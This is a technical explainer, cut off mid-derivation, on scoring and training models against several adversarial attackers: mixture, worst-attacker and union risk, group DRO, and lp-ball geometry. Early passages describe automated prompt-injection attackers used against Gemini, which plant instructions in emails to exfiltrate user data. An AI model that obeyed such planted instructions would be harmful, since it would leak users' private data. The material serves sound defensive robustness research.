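# Does robustness against a mixture of attackers cover each attacker separately?

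## Attackers, mixtures and unions

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct or safe outputs when someone alters its input to make it fail. The alteration may be faint noise on a photograph, or an instruction hidden in an email that an AI assistant reads. An attacker is a procedure that makes such alterations within the limits of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, how much, and what information about the model it can use. Developers usually face several attackers, so they train a model against a collection of them and measure how well it does overall. They also need to know whether each attacker in the collection has stopped working.

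Google DeepMind met this problem when it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist malicious instructions, planted in material such as emails, that tell the assistant to send the user's private data elsewhere (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). Three automated attackers supplied the seeds for the training examples. Two of them, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) and Actor-Critic, use a language model to reword the instruction in ordinary prose. The third, Beam Search, adds random tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. After training, the team ran all three afresh against the new model. Averaged across the three attackers and two test scenarios, the share of successful attacks was about 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0.

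The separate figures are much less even. In the calendar scenario, Beam Search's success rate dropped from 98.6% to zero and Actor-Critic's from 96.8% to 59.6%, while TAP's dropped only from 100% to 94.6%. The scenario may explain some of this, because the team had kept the calendar tool out of the training data. But TAP also succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario, whose tool was in the training data. A developer who saw only the average could conclude that the training had helped, but could not tell that TAP still worked nearly every time on calendar entries.

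### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and δ is the alteration. S is the set of alterations that the threat model permits. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most for each input. In the outer minimisation, the developer adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on those worst inputs. If the average came close to zero, almost no alteration in S would fool the model. That guarantee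 covers only alterations in S, and it holds only if the attacker has found the worst one for each input, which is hard to confirm for a large network.

For images, the usual way to search for the worst alteration is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change them so that the loss rises fastest, and take a small step that way.
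3. If the step has gone beyond the permitted distance, move back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then give the result to the model as a training example with the correct label.

Mądry and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, in 40 steps of 0.01. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of the clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack of a single large step. The adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% correctly against the strongest attack in their tests, which took 100 steps and was restarted 20 times. Researchers call the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under attack its robust accuracy. The remaining share, here 10.7%, is the risk, also called the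 attack success rate in work on language models.

### Limits on changes to an image

Defining the set S requires a way to measure the size of a change, and three are common. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the changes to each pixel, ignoring their signs. The ℓ2 size is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose one attacker brightens every pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1, a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 0.2 and an ℓ1 size of 0.4. Another attacker brightens only one pixel, by 0.3, so all three sizes are 0.3. The threat model "ℓ∞ at most 0.1" permits only the first change, while "ℓ1 at most 0.3" permits only the second.

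With real images the difference is far larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ attacker that moves every number by the full 0.03 changes the photograph by a total of about 92, nearly eight times the ℓ1 limit. An ℓ1 attacker can switch a dozen numbers from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is more than thirty times the ℓ∞ limit. The attackers also search differently, since the steepest step under an ℓ∞ limit moves every number by the same amount, whereas under an ℓ1 limit it moves only the number with the largest gradient.

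Early results gave some hope that training within one limit would carry over to others. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier, trained only against ℓ∞ changes, also resisted quite large ℓ2 changes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same model with a wider set of attacks, including some that need no gradients. Its accuracy was 88% under the ℓ∞ limit, 35% under an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, and zero when the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against image classifiers, each trained against one type. Training against strong elastic deformation, which warps the image, generally improved accuracy against strong deformation and lowered it against every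 other type. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a single model could resist several types at once, and proposed ways to train and score one. The problem is still open. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start from the observation that a model trained against ℓ∞ changes may remain vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes.

### Attackers of language models

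Threat models for text are mostly described in words, because no simple distance measure separates harmless sentences from harmful ones. Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions that should have no authority over it. If the text is in material the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page, the injection is indirect, and the user may never see it.

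The min-max problem has the same form, but the inner search has to change because an attacker cannot change a word by 0.01. One substitute is Beam Search in the Gemini work, which starts from a plain request for the private data, appends random tokens, and measures the probability that the model will comply. It keeps the tokens if the probability has risen and tries others if it hasn't. TAP doesn't use the probabilities; it compares the model's output with the function call that the attacker wants, and keeps the prompts whose outputs come closest.

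Both are examples of automated red-teaming, the use of a model or a search program to find inputs that make another model fail. People still do this by hand, but Shi and colleagues found that manual work could not scale as new versions of Gemini arrived. OpenAI reported that its internal automated red-teaming had uncovered a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and the company responded with a newly adversarially trained model. *GPT-Red* (2026) also trains the attacker, through self-play against defending models. Each such system adds another attacker to the collection, and evaluators must decide how to score them together.

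### Four ways to score several attackers

Suppose a developer tests a model on five inputs with three attackers, A, B and C. The results in the table below are invented. "Fails" means that the model failed against the attacker.

| Input | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C | At least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails |
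| 3 | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| 4 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 5 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Risk | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A mixture is a set of attackers with fixed weights, and its risk is the weighted average of their separate risks. With equal weights, the mixture risk here is 33%, so robust accuracy is 67%. If A instead has a weight of 10% and the other two have 45% each, the mixture risk falls to 24%, although the model has not changed. A developer who pools attack prompts into one test set may choose such weights without noticing, because each attacker is weighted by its share of the prompts.

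The worst attacker is the one with the highest risk when the developer measures each attacker separately. In the table, this is A, with a risk of 60%, so worst-attacker accuracy is 40%.

The union is a single adversary that picks the most damaging attacker for each input. It uses A on the first three inputs and C on the fourth, and fails only on the fifth. Its risk is 80%, and union accuracy, the share of inputs on which every attacker fails, is 20%. The model therefore scores 67%, 40% or 20% on the same fifteen tests, depending on how the results are combined.

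In symbols, let zᵢ equal 1 when attacker i succeeds on an input and 0 when it does not, and let wᵢ be its weight. Then

$$R_{\text{mixture}}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[z_i],\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\max_i \mathbb{E}[z_i],\qquad R_{\text{union}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i z_i\big]$$

where E is the average over inputs. The worst-attacker and union risks differ only in the order of two operations. The first averages over inputs and then picks an attacker; the second picks an attacker for each input and then averages. The union therefore depends on which inputs the attackers break, as well as on how many. If C had broken input 1 instead of input 4, every attacker's own risk would be the same as before, but the union risk would be 60%. Nobody can work out a union from the separate rates alone.

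Average, worst-attacker and union accuracy differ in practice. One digit classifier in the work of Maini and colleagues had robust accuracies of 51.0%, 61.9% and 52.6% against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Its plain average was 55%, its worst-attacker accuracy 51%, and its union accuracy 42.1%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, the average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below the accuracy for ℓ∞ alone, and the worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

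Which of these scores is appropriate depends on what the attacker can do. Shi and colleagues assume someone who must write one malicious text in advance and use it against many conversations without knowing their contents. Such a person picks the text that works best overall, so the score against the worst attacker is close to the right measure. The union is a closer measure for someone who can try one method after another on the same input and see when one works.

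The names don't reliably show which quantity is meant, and "worst case" is the most misleading. In *PIPETTE* (2026), which tests language-model agents against prompt injection, the worst-case attack success rate is the highest of three attackers' separate rates. That would be 60% in the table above. Maini and colleagues take the worst case over attacks for each example, which would give 80%. Tramèr and Boneh call this second quantity the "max" risk, and others call it union risk. *Render Before Reading* (2026), also on prompt injection, reports the success rate of a union of attacks and warns that it need not equal the highest single rate, because different attacks may succeed on different cases. When reading a worst-case figure, it is safest to check whether the maximum was taken before or after averaging. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest individual accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) notes.

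A combined attack is different because it applies two or more attack types to the same input. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) contains an early example, which rotates a handwritten digit by 20 degrees and then adds noise with a gradient attack. This evaded the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against such noise, but the threat model was wider because the attacker could rotate the digit as well as add the noise. Tramèr and Boneh made the comparison stricter by dividing one budget between the two, so their attacker may use, for example, 40% of the permitted noise and 60% of the permitted rotation.

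The table is not enough to determine the risk from a combined attack. Input 5 withstands A, B and C one at a time, but only a further test would show whether it withstands A and B together at half strength.

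## What a score against a mixture guarantees about each attacker

A mixture score puts a ceiling on each attacker's risk, but the ceiling is often too high to be useful. Let Rᵢ be the risk from attacker i and wᵢ its weight, so that the mixture risk is the sum of the terms wᵢRᵢ. Risks cannot be negative, so no single term can exceed the sum. Dividing by the weight gives

$$R_i \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{R_{\text{mixture}}}{w_i}\Big)$$

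where the 1 is there because no risk can exceed 100%. With ten equally weighted attackers, an average risk of 5% allows one of them to succeed on half of all inputs, provided that the other nine never succeed. An attacker with a weight of 1% can succeed every time while the mixture risk is only 1%. This can easily happen in a pooled test set. If a model fails on ten of 1,000 attack prompts, those ten may be the only prompts that one attacker contributed.

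A developer can also use the bound to work out how low the average must be. To guarantee that none of ten equally weighted attackers succeeds more than 5% of the time, the average risk must be at most 0.5%. To guarantee the same limit for an attacker with a weight of 1%, the mixture risk must be at most 0.05%. Few defences come near such figures. In the calendar scenario of the Gemini work, the average over the three attackers after training was 51.4%. Dividing that by a weight of one third gives a bound above 100%, so the average could not rule out TAP's near-total success.

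The average error rate alone can't give a tighter upper limit on the error rate against one attacker. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies the error rate on the worst-off fraction α of a data set. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, it gets each example either right or wrong, and the wrong ones fill the worst-off fraction first. The error rate there is R/α, up to a maximum of 100%, where R is the average error rate. A classifier that is 90% accurate is therefore wrong on every example in its worst tenth. One attacker's inputs need not be that tenth, but we can only tell from separate results for that attacker.

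### From the mean to the union

With equal weights, the scores from the previous section always fall in the same order:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i \;\le\; R_{\text{union}} \;\le\; \sum_i R_i$$

where k is the number of attackers. A mean cannot exceed its largest entry. The union succeeds on every input that the worst attacker breaks, and perhaps on others, so its risk is at least as high. It cannot exceed the sum, because the sum counts every broken input at least once and counts an input twice if two attackers break it.

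Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞ noise and against small rotations and shifts. Its risk was 10.4% for noise and 14.4% for rotations and shifts. The risk rose from 12.4% for the mean to 14.4% for the worst attacker, 16.2% for the union and 24.8% for the sum. The sum exceeds the union by 8.6 points because it counts twice the 8.6% of inputs that both attackers broke. Only noise broke another 1.8%, and only rotations and shifts broke another 5.8%. The union was close to the worst attacker's risk because most of the digits broken by noise were also broken by rotations and shifts.

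A low union risk therefore limits the risk from every attacker in the set, as the evaluator ran it. If the union risk is 3%, no attacker succeeds on more than 3% of inputs, whatever its weight in the mixture. A high union risk is harder to interpret. Ten attackers that each break a different 5% of inputs have a union risk of 50%, although none of them is very successful alone. If they all break the same 5%, the union risk is 5%.

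The mean also bounds the union risk, which is at most the sum of the attackers' individual risks. With equal weights, that sum is k times the mean, so ten attackers with a mean risk of 5% have a union risk of at most 50%, the same ceiling as for a single attacker. This bound may be good enough for two or three attackers and a very low mean.

### Every mixture, or only one

Robustness to every mixture is the same as robustness to each attacker. For a given model, a weighted average of the risks can never exceed the largest of them, and it reaches the largest when all the weight is on that attacker:

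$$\max_{w}\,\sum_i w_i R_i \;=\; \max_i R_i$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to compare a few groups instead of searching over infinitely many mixtures. If a model's risk is below 5% for every possible set of weights, it is below 5% for each attacker. A test with one set of weights checks only one mixture.

The order of choices also matters. If a developer fixes the weights and then trains a model, the model will suit those weights, but an attacker who sees the finished model can put all the weight on whatever works against it. Saying that each mixture has some model that does well against it is therefore much weaker than saying that a single model does well against every mixture.

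Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) uses it to introduce games of pure conflict. Suppose the developer's model is a choice of move and the three attackers are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Score the risk as 100% if the developer loses, 50% for a draw and 0% if the developer wins.

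| Developer plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Equal mixture | Worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Always paper | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Always scissors | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Each move a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

"Always rock" is a best response to the equal mixture, since no other strategy has a lower risk against that mixture, but it loses to paper every time. A developer who optimised perfectly against the mixture could end up with this strategy and would not be able to detect the problem from the mixture score.

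The equal mixture is already the hardest, so choosing another would not help. If the attacker played rock more often than scissors, for example, "always paper" would bring the risk below 50%. John von Neumann proved, in the minimax theorem, that the lowest risk the developer can achieve against the hardest mixture equals the lowest worst-attacker risk the developer can achieve by randomising. Both are 50% here.

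The theorem does not guarantee that training against the hardest mixture produces a minimax strategy, meaning one with the lowest possible worst-attacker risk. A minimax strategy is always a best response to that mixture, but other strategies may tie with it, as all three fixed moves do here. The tied strategies have the same weighted average risk and differ only in how that risk is spread over the attackers.

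Sometimes the model with the lowest worst-attacker risk doesn't have the lowest mixture risk under any weighting. Suppose the developer can produce only three models. Model X always withstands attacker A and always fails against B. Model Y does the reverse. Model Z fails 60% of the time against each. Z has the lowest worst-attacker risk, at 60% compared with 100% for X and Y. But under any weighting, X or Y has a mixture risk of 50% or less, so minimizing mixture risk never selects Z. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar example with two data points, where the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but any fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. They also prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a developer cannot count on finding such weights.

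### Randomising over several models

One way round this is to change the mixture during training and keep all the models that result. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, analysed the following procedure:

1. Give every attacker the same weight.
2. Train a model to do well against the current mixture.
3. Add up each attacker's loss over all the models so far, and give exponentially more weight to attackers with higher totals.
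4. Repeat for T rounds, then answer each query with one of the T models, picked at random.

In rock-paper-scissors, a developer who starts with rock sees the weight move to paper and responds with scissors. The weight then moves to rock, and the developer responds with paper. Each response is a fixed move that loses to another move, but their average over the rounds approaches the random strategy in the last row of the table.

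If every round finds the best model for its mixture and losses lie between 0 and 1, the worst expected loss is at most √(2 ln m / T) above the lowest that any single model could achieve, where m is the number of attackers and T is the number of rounds. For ten attackers and a gap of 0.05, that takes about 1,840 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and Chen and colleagues found that the method beat training on the average in tests on handwritten digits with several kinds of corruption. Still, each round involves training a network, so the guarantee takes a lot of compute.

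The guarantee also depends on choosing the classifier at random. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k classifiers and k data distributions, in which each classifier fails completely on one distribution and is perfect on the rest. Choosing among them at random gives an expected risk of only 1/k on every distribution, but a developer who draws one classifier and deploys it has a system that always fails on one of them. With ten attackers, that system could be described as having a 10% expected risk against each, although its actual risk against one of them is 100%.

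Drawing a new model for each query does help. Zhai and colleagues describe five models, each 90% accurate, of which at least four are right on any input. Choosing one at random keeps the average accuracy at 90% but cuts the error rate on the worst tenth of inputs from 100% to 20%. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example where a randomised classifier makes any attack fail half the time, and proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise. These probabilities apply to a single attempt, though, and an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly will eventually draw a model that fails.

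The models can be combined into one fixed classifier, but the guarantee on its failure rate may be weaker. Chen and colleagues show that averaging the models' predictions preserves the guarantee for common training losses, such as cross-entropy. Evaluators usually count failures instead, and a majority vote can double the failure rate. The vote is wrong only when at least half the models are wrong, so if the models are wrong 10% of the time on average, the vote is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. Larsen and colleagues prove that finding a single classifier as good as the randomised one is computationally hard in general. It becomes tractable when all the distributions agree on the correct label for each input, as they usually should when an attacker's changes don't alter the right answer.

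### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains one model for the worst component directly. The developer divides the training data into known groups and minimises the highest of the groups' average losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. If each group contains the inputs from one attacker, this is the worst-attacker objective. The "max" strategy in adversarial training instead optimizes robustness against the union of attacks, by training on the worst attack for each input.

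Sagawa and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives each group a weight. At every step, it draws examples from the groups, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model in proportion to those weights. They tested it on natural groups in three data sets. In one of these, CelebA, the task was to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Less than 1% of the training photographs (1,387 of 162,770) showed blond men. A network trained on the average loss reached 94.8% accuracy on new photographs, but 41.1% on the worst group.

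Group DRO at first made no difference, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network was large enough to classify every training photograph correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the worst-group objective had almost nothing left to improve. The failures appeared only on new photographs, where the model generalised much worse to the small group than to the others. Group DRO helped once it was combined with regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With a penalty on large parameters a thousand times stronger than usual, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group, while training on the average loss reached 37.8%. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

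The same may well happen with attackers. Tramèr and Boneh's photograph classifiers, trained against two attackers at once, also reached 100% accuracy on their training examples. On new photographs, the classifier trained against the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise for each image had a union accuracy of 61.1%. Perfect accuracy against training attacks therefore does not show that a worst-case objective has made a classifier robust to both attackers on new photographs.

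Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a fixed mixture that weighted every group equally, tuning each method separately. The fixed mixture did nearly as well on CelebA, with 83.3% accuracy on the worst group against 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the fixed mixture reached 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for training on the average loss and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weights had put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of others, and some groups are harder to learn than their size suggests.

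### Learning from several distributions

Multi-distribution learning is the theoretical study of the same aim. A learner can draw examples from n distributions and wants a model whose highest risk over them is close to the lowest achievable, using as few examples as possible. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, treat this as a game between a learner and an opponent who shifts weight towards the distributions on which the learner does badly. The learner then draws more of its examples from those distributions. Apart from constant factors, the number of examples needed is

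$$\frac{\log|H| + n\log(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where |H| is the number of models to choose from, ε is the permitted gap from the lowest achievable worst risk, and δ is the chance that the procedure fails. Earlier methods that chose all their samples in advance multiplied log|H| by n. If log|H| is 1,000, with ten distributions and a δ of 1%, the top of the fraction is about 1,070 instead of about 10,070. Covering ten distributions then costs only slightly more than learning one.

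Sampling on demand requires collecting more data during training, and each round of attack generation takes time. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) show in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that about √k rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for k distributions with a near-optimal number of examples.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also turned their method into a training algorithm for large networks and repeated the tests by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO draws equally from all groups and multiplies the losses by the weights, while the newer algorithm uses the weights to decide which examples to draw. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background is usually a clue to the type of bird.

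| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| On-demand sampling, standard settings | 86.4% | 88.9% | 70.3% |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| On-demand sampling, early stopping | 87.1% | 90.6% | 43.1% |

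On CelebA, the newer method matched group DRO without the strong regularisation that group DRO needed. Haghtalab and her co-authors conclude that reweighting the losses makes the opponent too weak, and they dispute that strong regularisation is essential. The results on the two image tasks support them. On MultiNLI, however, group DRO with early stopping was best, and early stopping made the newer method much worse. A developer would have to try both methods and check their performance on the worst group, using data kept out of training.

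Both approaches guarantee a worst risk close to the lowest achievable, which may still be high if no available model can withstand all the attackers. They also assume that the distributions stay fixed. This holds for attack prompts written in advance, but not for an attacker that searches again after each update to the model, because its inputs then come from a new distribution.

### What a low union risk leaves open

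The union is the strictest of the scores so far, but it counts only the failures that the attackers' searches found, so the measured union risk is a lower bound on the true risk, ignoring sampling error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes this criticism of the standard collections of image attacks, whose results don't show how far they are from the worst case. The gap can be very large for language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), most of the non-random defences tested had a robust accuracy near zero once the attacker could read the model's parameters and adapt the search to the defence.

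Low risk under one limit on the size of the change guarantees low risk under smaller limits, which permit fewer alterations, but not under larger ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that robust accuracy may fall at different rates in different models as the limit grows. Suppose one classifier has a robust accuracy of 70% when each pixel may change by up to 0.03 and 20% when it may change by up to 0.06, while another has 60% and 45%. A test at 0.03 alone would favour the first, though the second is much more accurate against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.06.

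Finally, a union score covers only the attackers included in the union. Adding another can raise the union risk but never lower it, so two models' union scores are comparable only if both faced the same set. The added attacker can raise the risk even if it only combines kinds of change already in the union. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier was 83.8% accurate against the union of noise and rotation attacks, but 62.6% accurate against an attack that combined the two.

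## Choosing the attackers: which overlap, which conflict and what combinations add

Training against more attackers takes more compute. With the methods that Tramèr and Boneh proposed, compute grows in proportion to the number of attackers, because each attack runs on each training example. Some attackers may be unnecessary because training against another already covers the same changes. Others may conflict, so that resisting one makes a model more vulnerable to another. A model that resists two attackers separately may still fail when someone combines them. A developer can work out part of this from the threat models before training.

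### When one limit contains another

Researchers call the set of all changes up to a given size a ball, and the size limit its radius. If one attacker's ball lies inside another's, a model that withstands every change in the larger ball also withstands every change in the smaller one.

The ℓ2 size of a change is never more than its ℓ1 size, so an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the ℓ1 ball of radius r. The largest ℓ∞ ball it contains has a much smaller radius, r/√d, because an attacker who moves all d values of an image by a makes a change of ℓ2 size a√d.

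A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore has a radius of about 0.009, or slightly more than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used covers neither their ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 nor their ℓ1 limit of 12. It would have to be about 1.7 to contain the ℓ∞ ball and 12 to contain the ℓ1 ball.

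When one ball contains another, robustness to the worst change in the larger ball covers the smaller one, but an attack may not find that worst change. An ℓ2 search tends to spread its change over many pixels, so it could miss a change to a few pixels that an ℓ1 search would find. It is therefore reasonable to drop a contained attacker from training, but not from testing.

### Two attackers that cover a third

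Robustness against two attackers can also guarantee robustness against a third whose ball lies inside neither of theirs. Croce and Hein (2019) proved this for affine classifiers in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. An affine classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Changes to a two-pixel image can be plotted on a graph, with one axis for each pixel. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is then a square that extends 0.1 in each direction along both axes, and an ℓ1 limit of 0.15 is a diamond with its tips at 0.15. The decision boundary of an affine classifier is a straight line, so if the square and the diamond both lie on the same side of it, every point between them does too. The classifier therefore withstands every change in the convex hull of the two shapes, which is the area inside a rubber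 band stretched around both. This area contains a circle of radius 0.134, whereas the largest circle inside the square has a radius of 0.1 and the largest inside the diamond has a radius of 0.106.

The same argument works for larger images, where the boundary is a flat surface. Let ε₁ be the ℓ1 limit and ε∞ the ℓ∞ limit, with neither ball inside the other. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull has the radius

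$$r_2=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. When ε₁ is a whole multiple of ε∞, α is zero and the radius is simply √(ε₁ε∞).

An affine classifier that withstands both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers is also safe from an ℓ2 attacker up to this simpler radius, √(ε₁ε∞). Suppose an attacker must lower the weighted total by m to change the answer. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the total by ε₁ max|w|. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel by the full amount and lowers the total by ε∞ Σ|w|. If both fail, max|w| is below m/ε₁ and Σ|w| is below m/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights is at most max|w| times Σ|w|, so the ℓ2 norm of the weights is below m/√(ε₁ε∞). An ℓ2 attacker with limit r lowers the total by at most r times that norm, so it fails if r is at most √(ε₁ε∞).

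The table gives the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball in each set, calculated with Croce and Hein's formulas. The second row uses their CIFAR-10 limits and the third uses those of Maini and colleagues.

| Image and limits | ℓ∞ ball alone | ℓ1 ball alone | Union of the two | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, ε∞ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| CIFAR-10, ε∞ = 2/255, ε₁ = 2 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
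| CIFAR-10, ε∞ = 0.03, ε₁ = 12 | 0.030 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.600 |

In the third row, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.6, which is larger than the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used. An affine classifier that withstood their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers would therefore withstand their ℓ2 attacker too. The union alone guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius below 0.25.

Many neural networks are affine only in pieces. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divides the space of images into regions and is affine within each. The hull guarantee holds only up to the edge of the region around a given image. Croce and Hein added a penalty to the training loss that pushes these edges and the decision boundaries away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, with the limits in the second row and an ℓ2 limit of 0.1,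 they could prove that the resulting classifier withstood all three attackers on 35% of test images. The other methods they compared reached at most 2%. The guarantee came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 53% compared with 65% for a classifier that they trained adversarially against all three attackers. The adversarially trained classifier withstood every attack they tried on 43% of images, but they could prove nothing about its robustness.

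*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses this geometry to choose attackers. If the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains the threat model's ℓ2 ball, the developer trains only against the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers, using one or the other for each batch of images. This takes about as much compute as training against one attacker. The rule is only a heuristic for an ordinary network, because the region around each image where the network is affine may be too small. The developer therefore still has to run ℓ2 attacks on the finished model.

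Another option is to train against ℓ2 alone. Kang and colleagues found that ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against all the other attacks they tried, including elastic deformation. ℓ2 is therefore a sensible choice for someone who can train against only one attacker, though it does not make the model robust to the rest.

### Attackers that conflict

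Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple task in which resistance to one attacker rules out resistance to another. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with a high probability, say 95%, and is the opposite of the label otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1. The shift η is small, at α/√d for some constant α.

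With 10,000 weak features and an α of 2, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sign of their sum matches the label 97.7% of the time, because the small shifts add up while most of the noise cancels out.

The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.04. This hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, but it can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. The ℓ1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, when that sum is typically around 200.

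A classifier could use either kind of feature. Their accuracies are as follows:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 | ℓ1 limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attacker. The proof uses inputs whose strong feature comes from the distribution for +1 and whose weak features come from the distribution for −1. Such an input arises either when the label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker has flipped the weak features, or when the label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker has flipped the strong one. The two cases produce identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other.

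Let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and p₋₊ the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse kind, whose strong feature comes from the distribution for −1 and whose weak features come from the one for +1. Its accuracies against the two attacks are

$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

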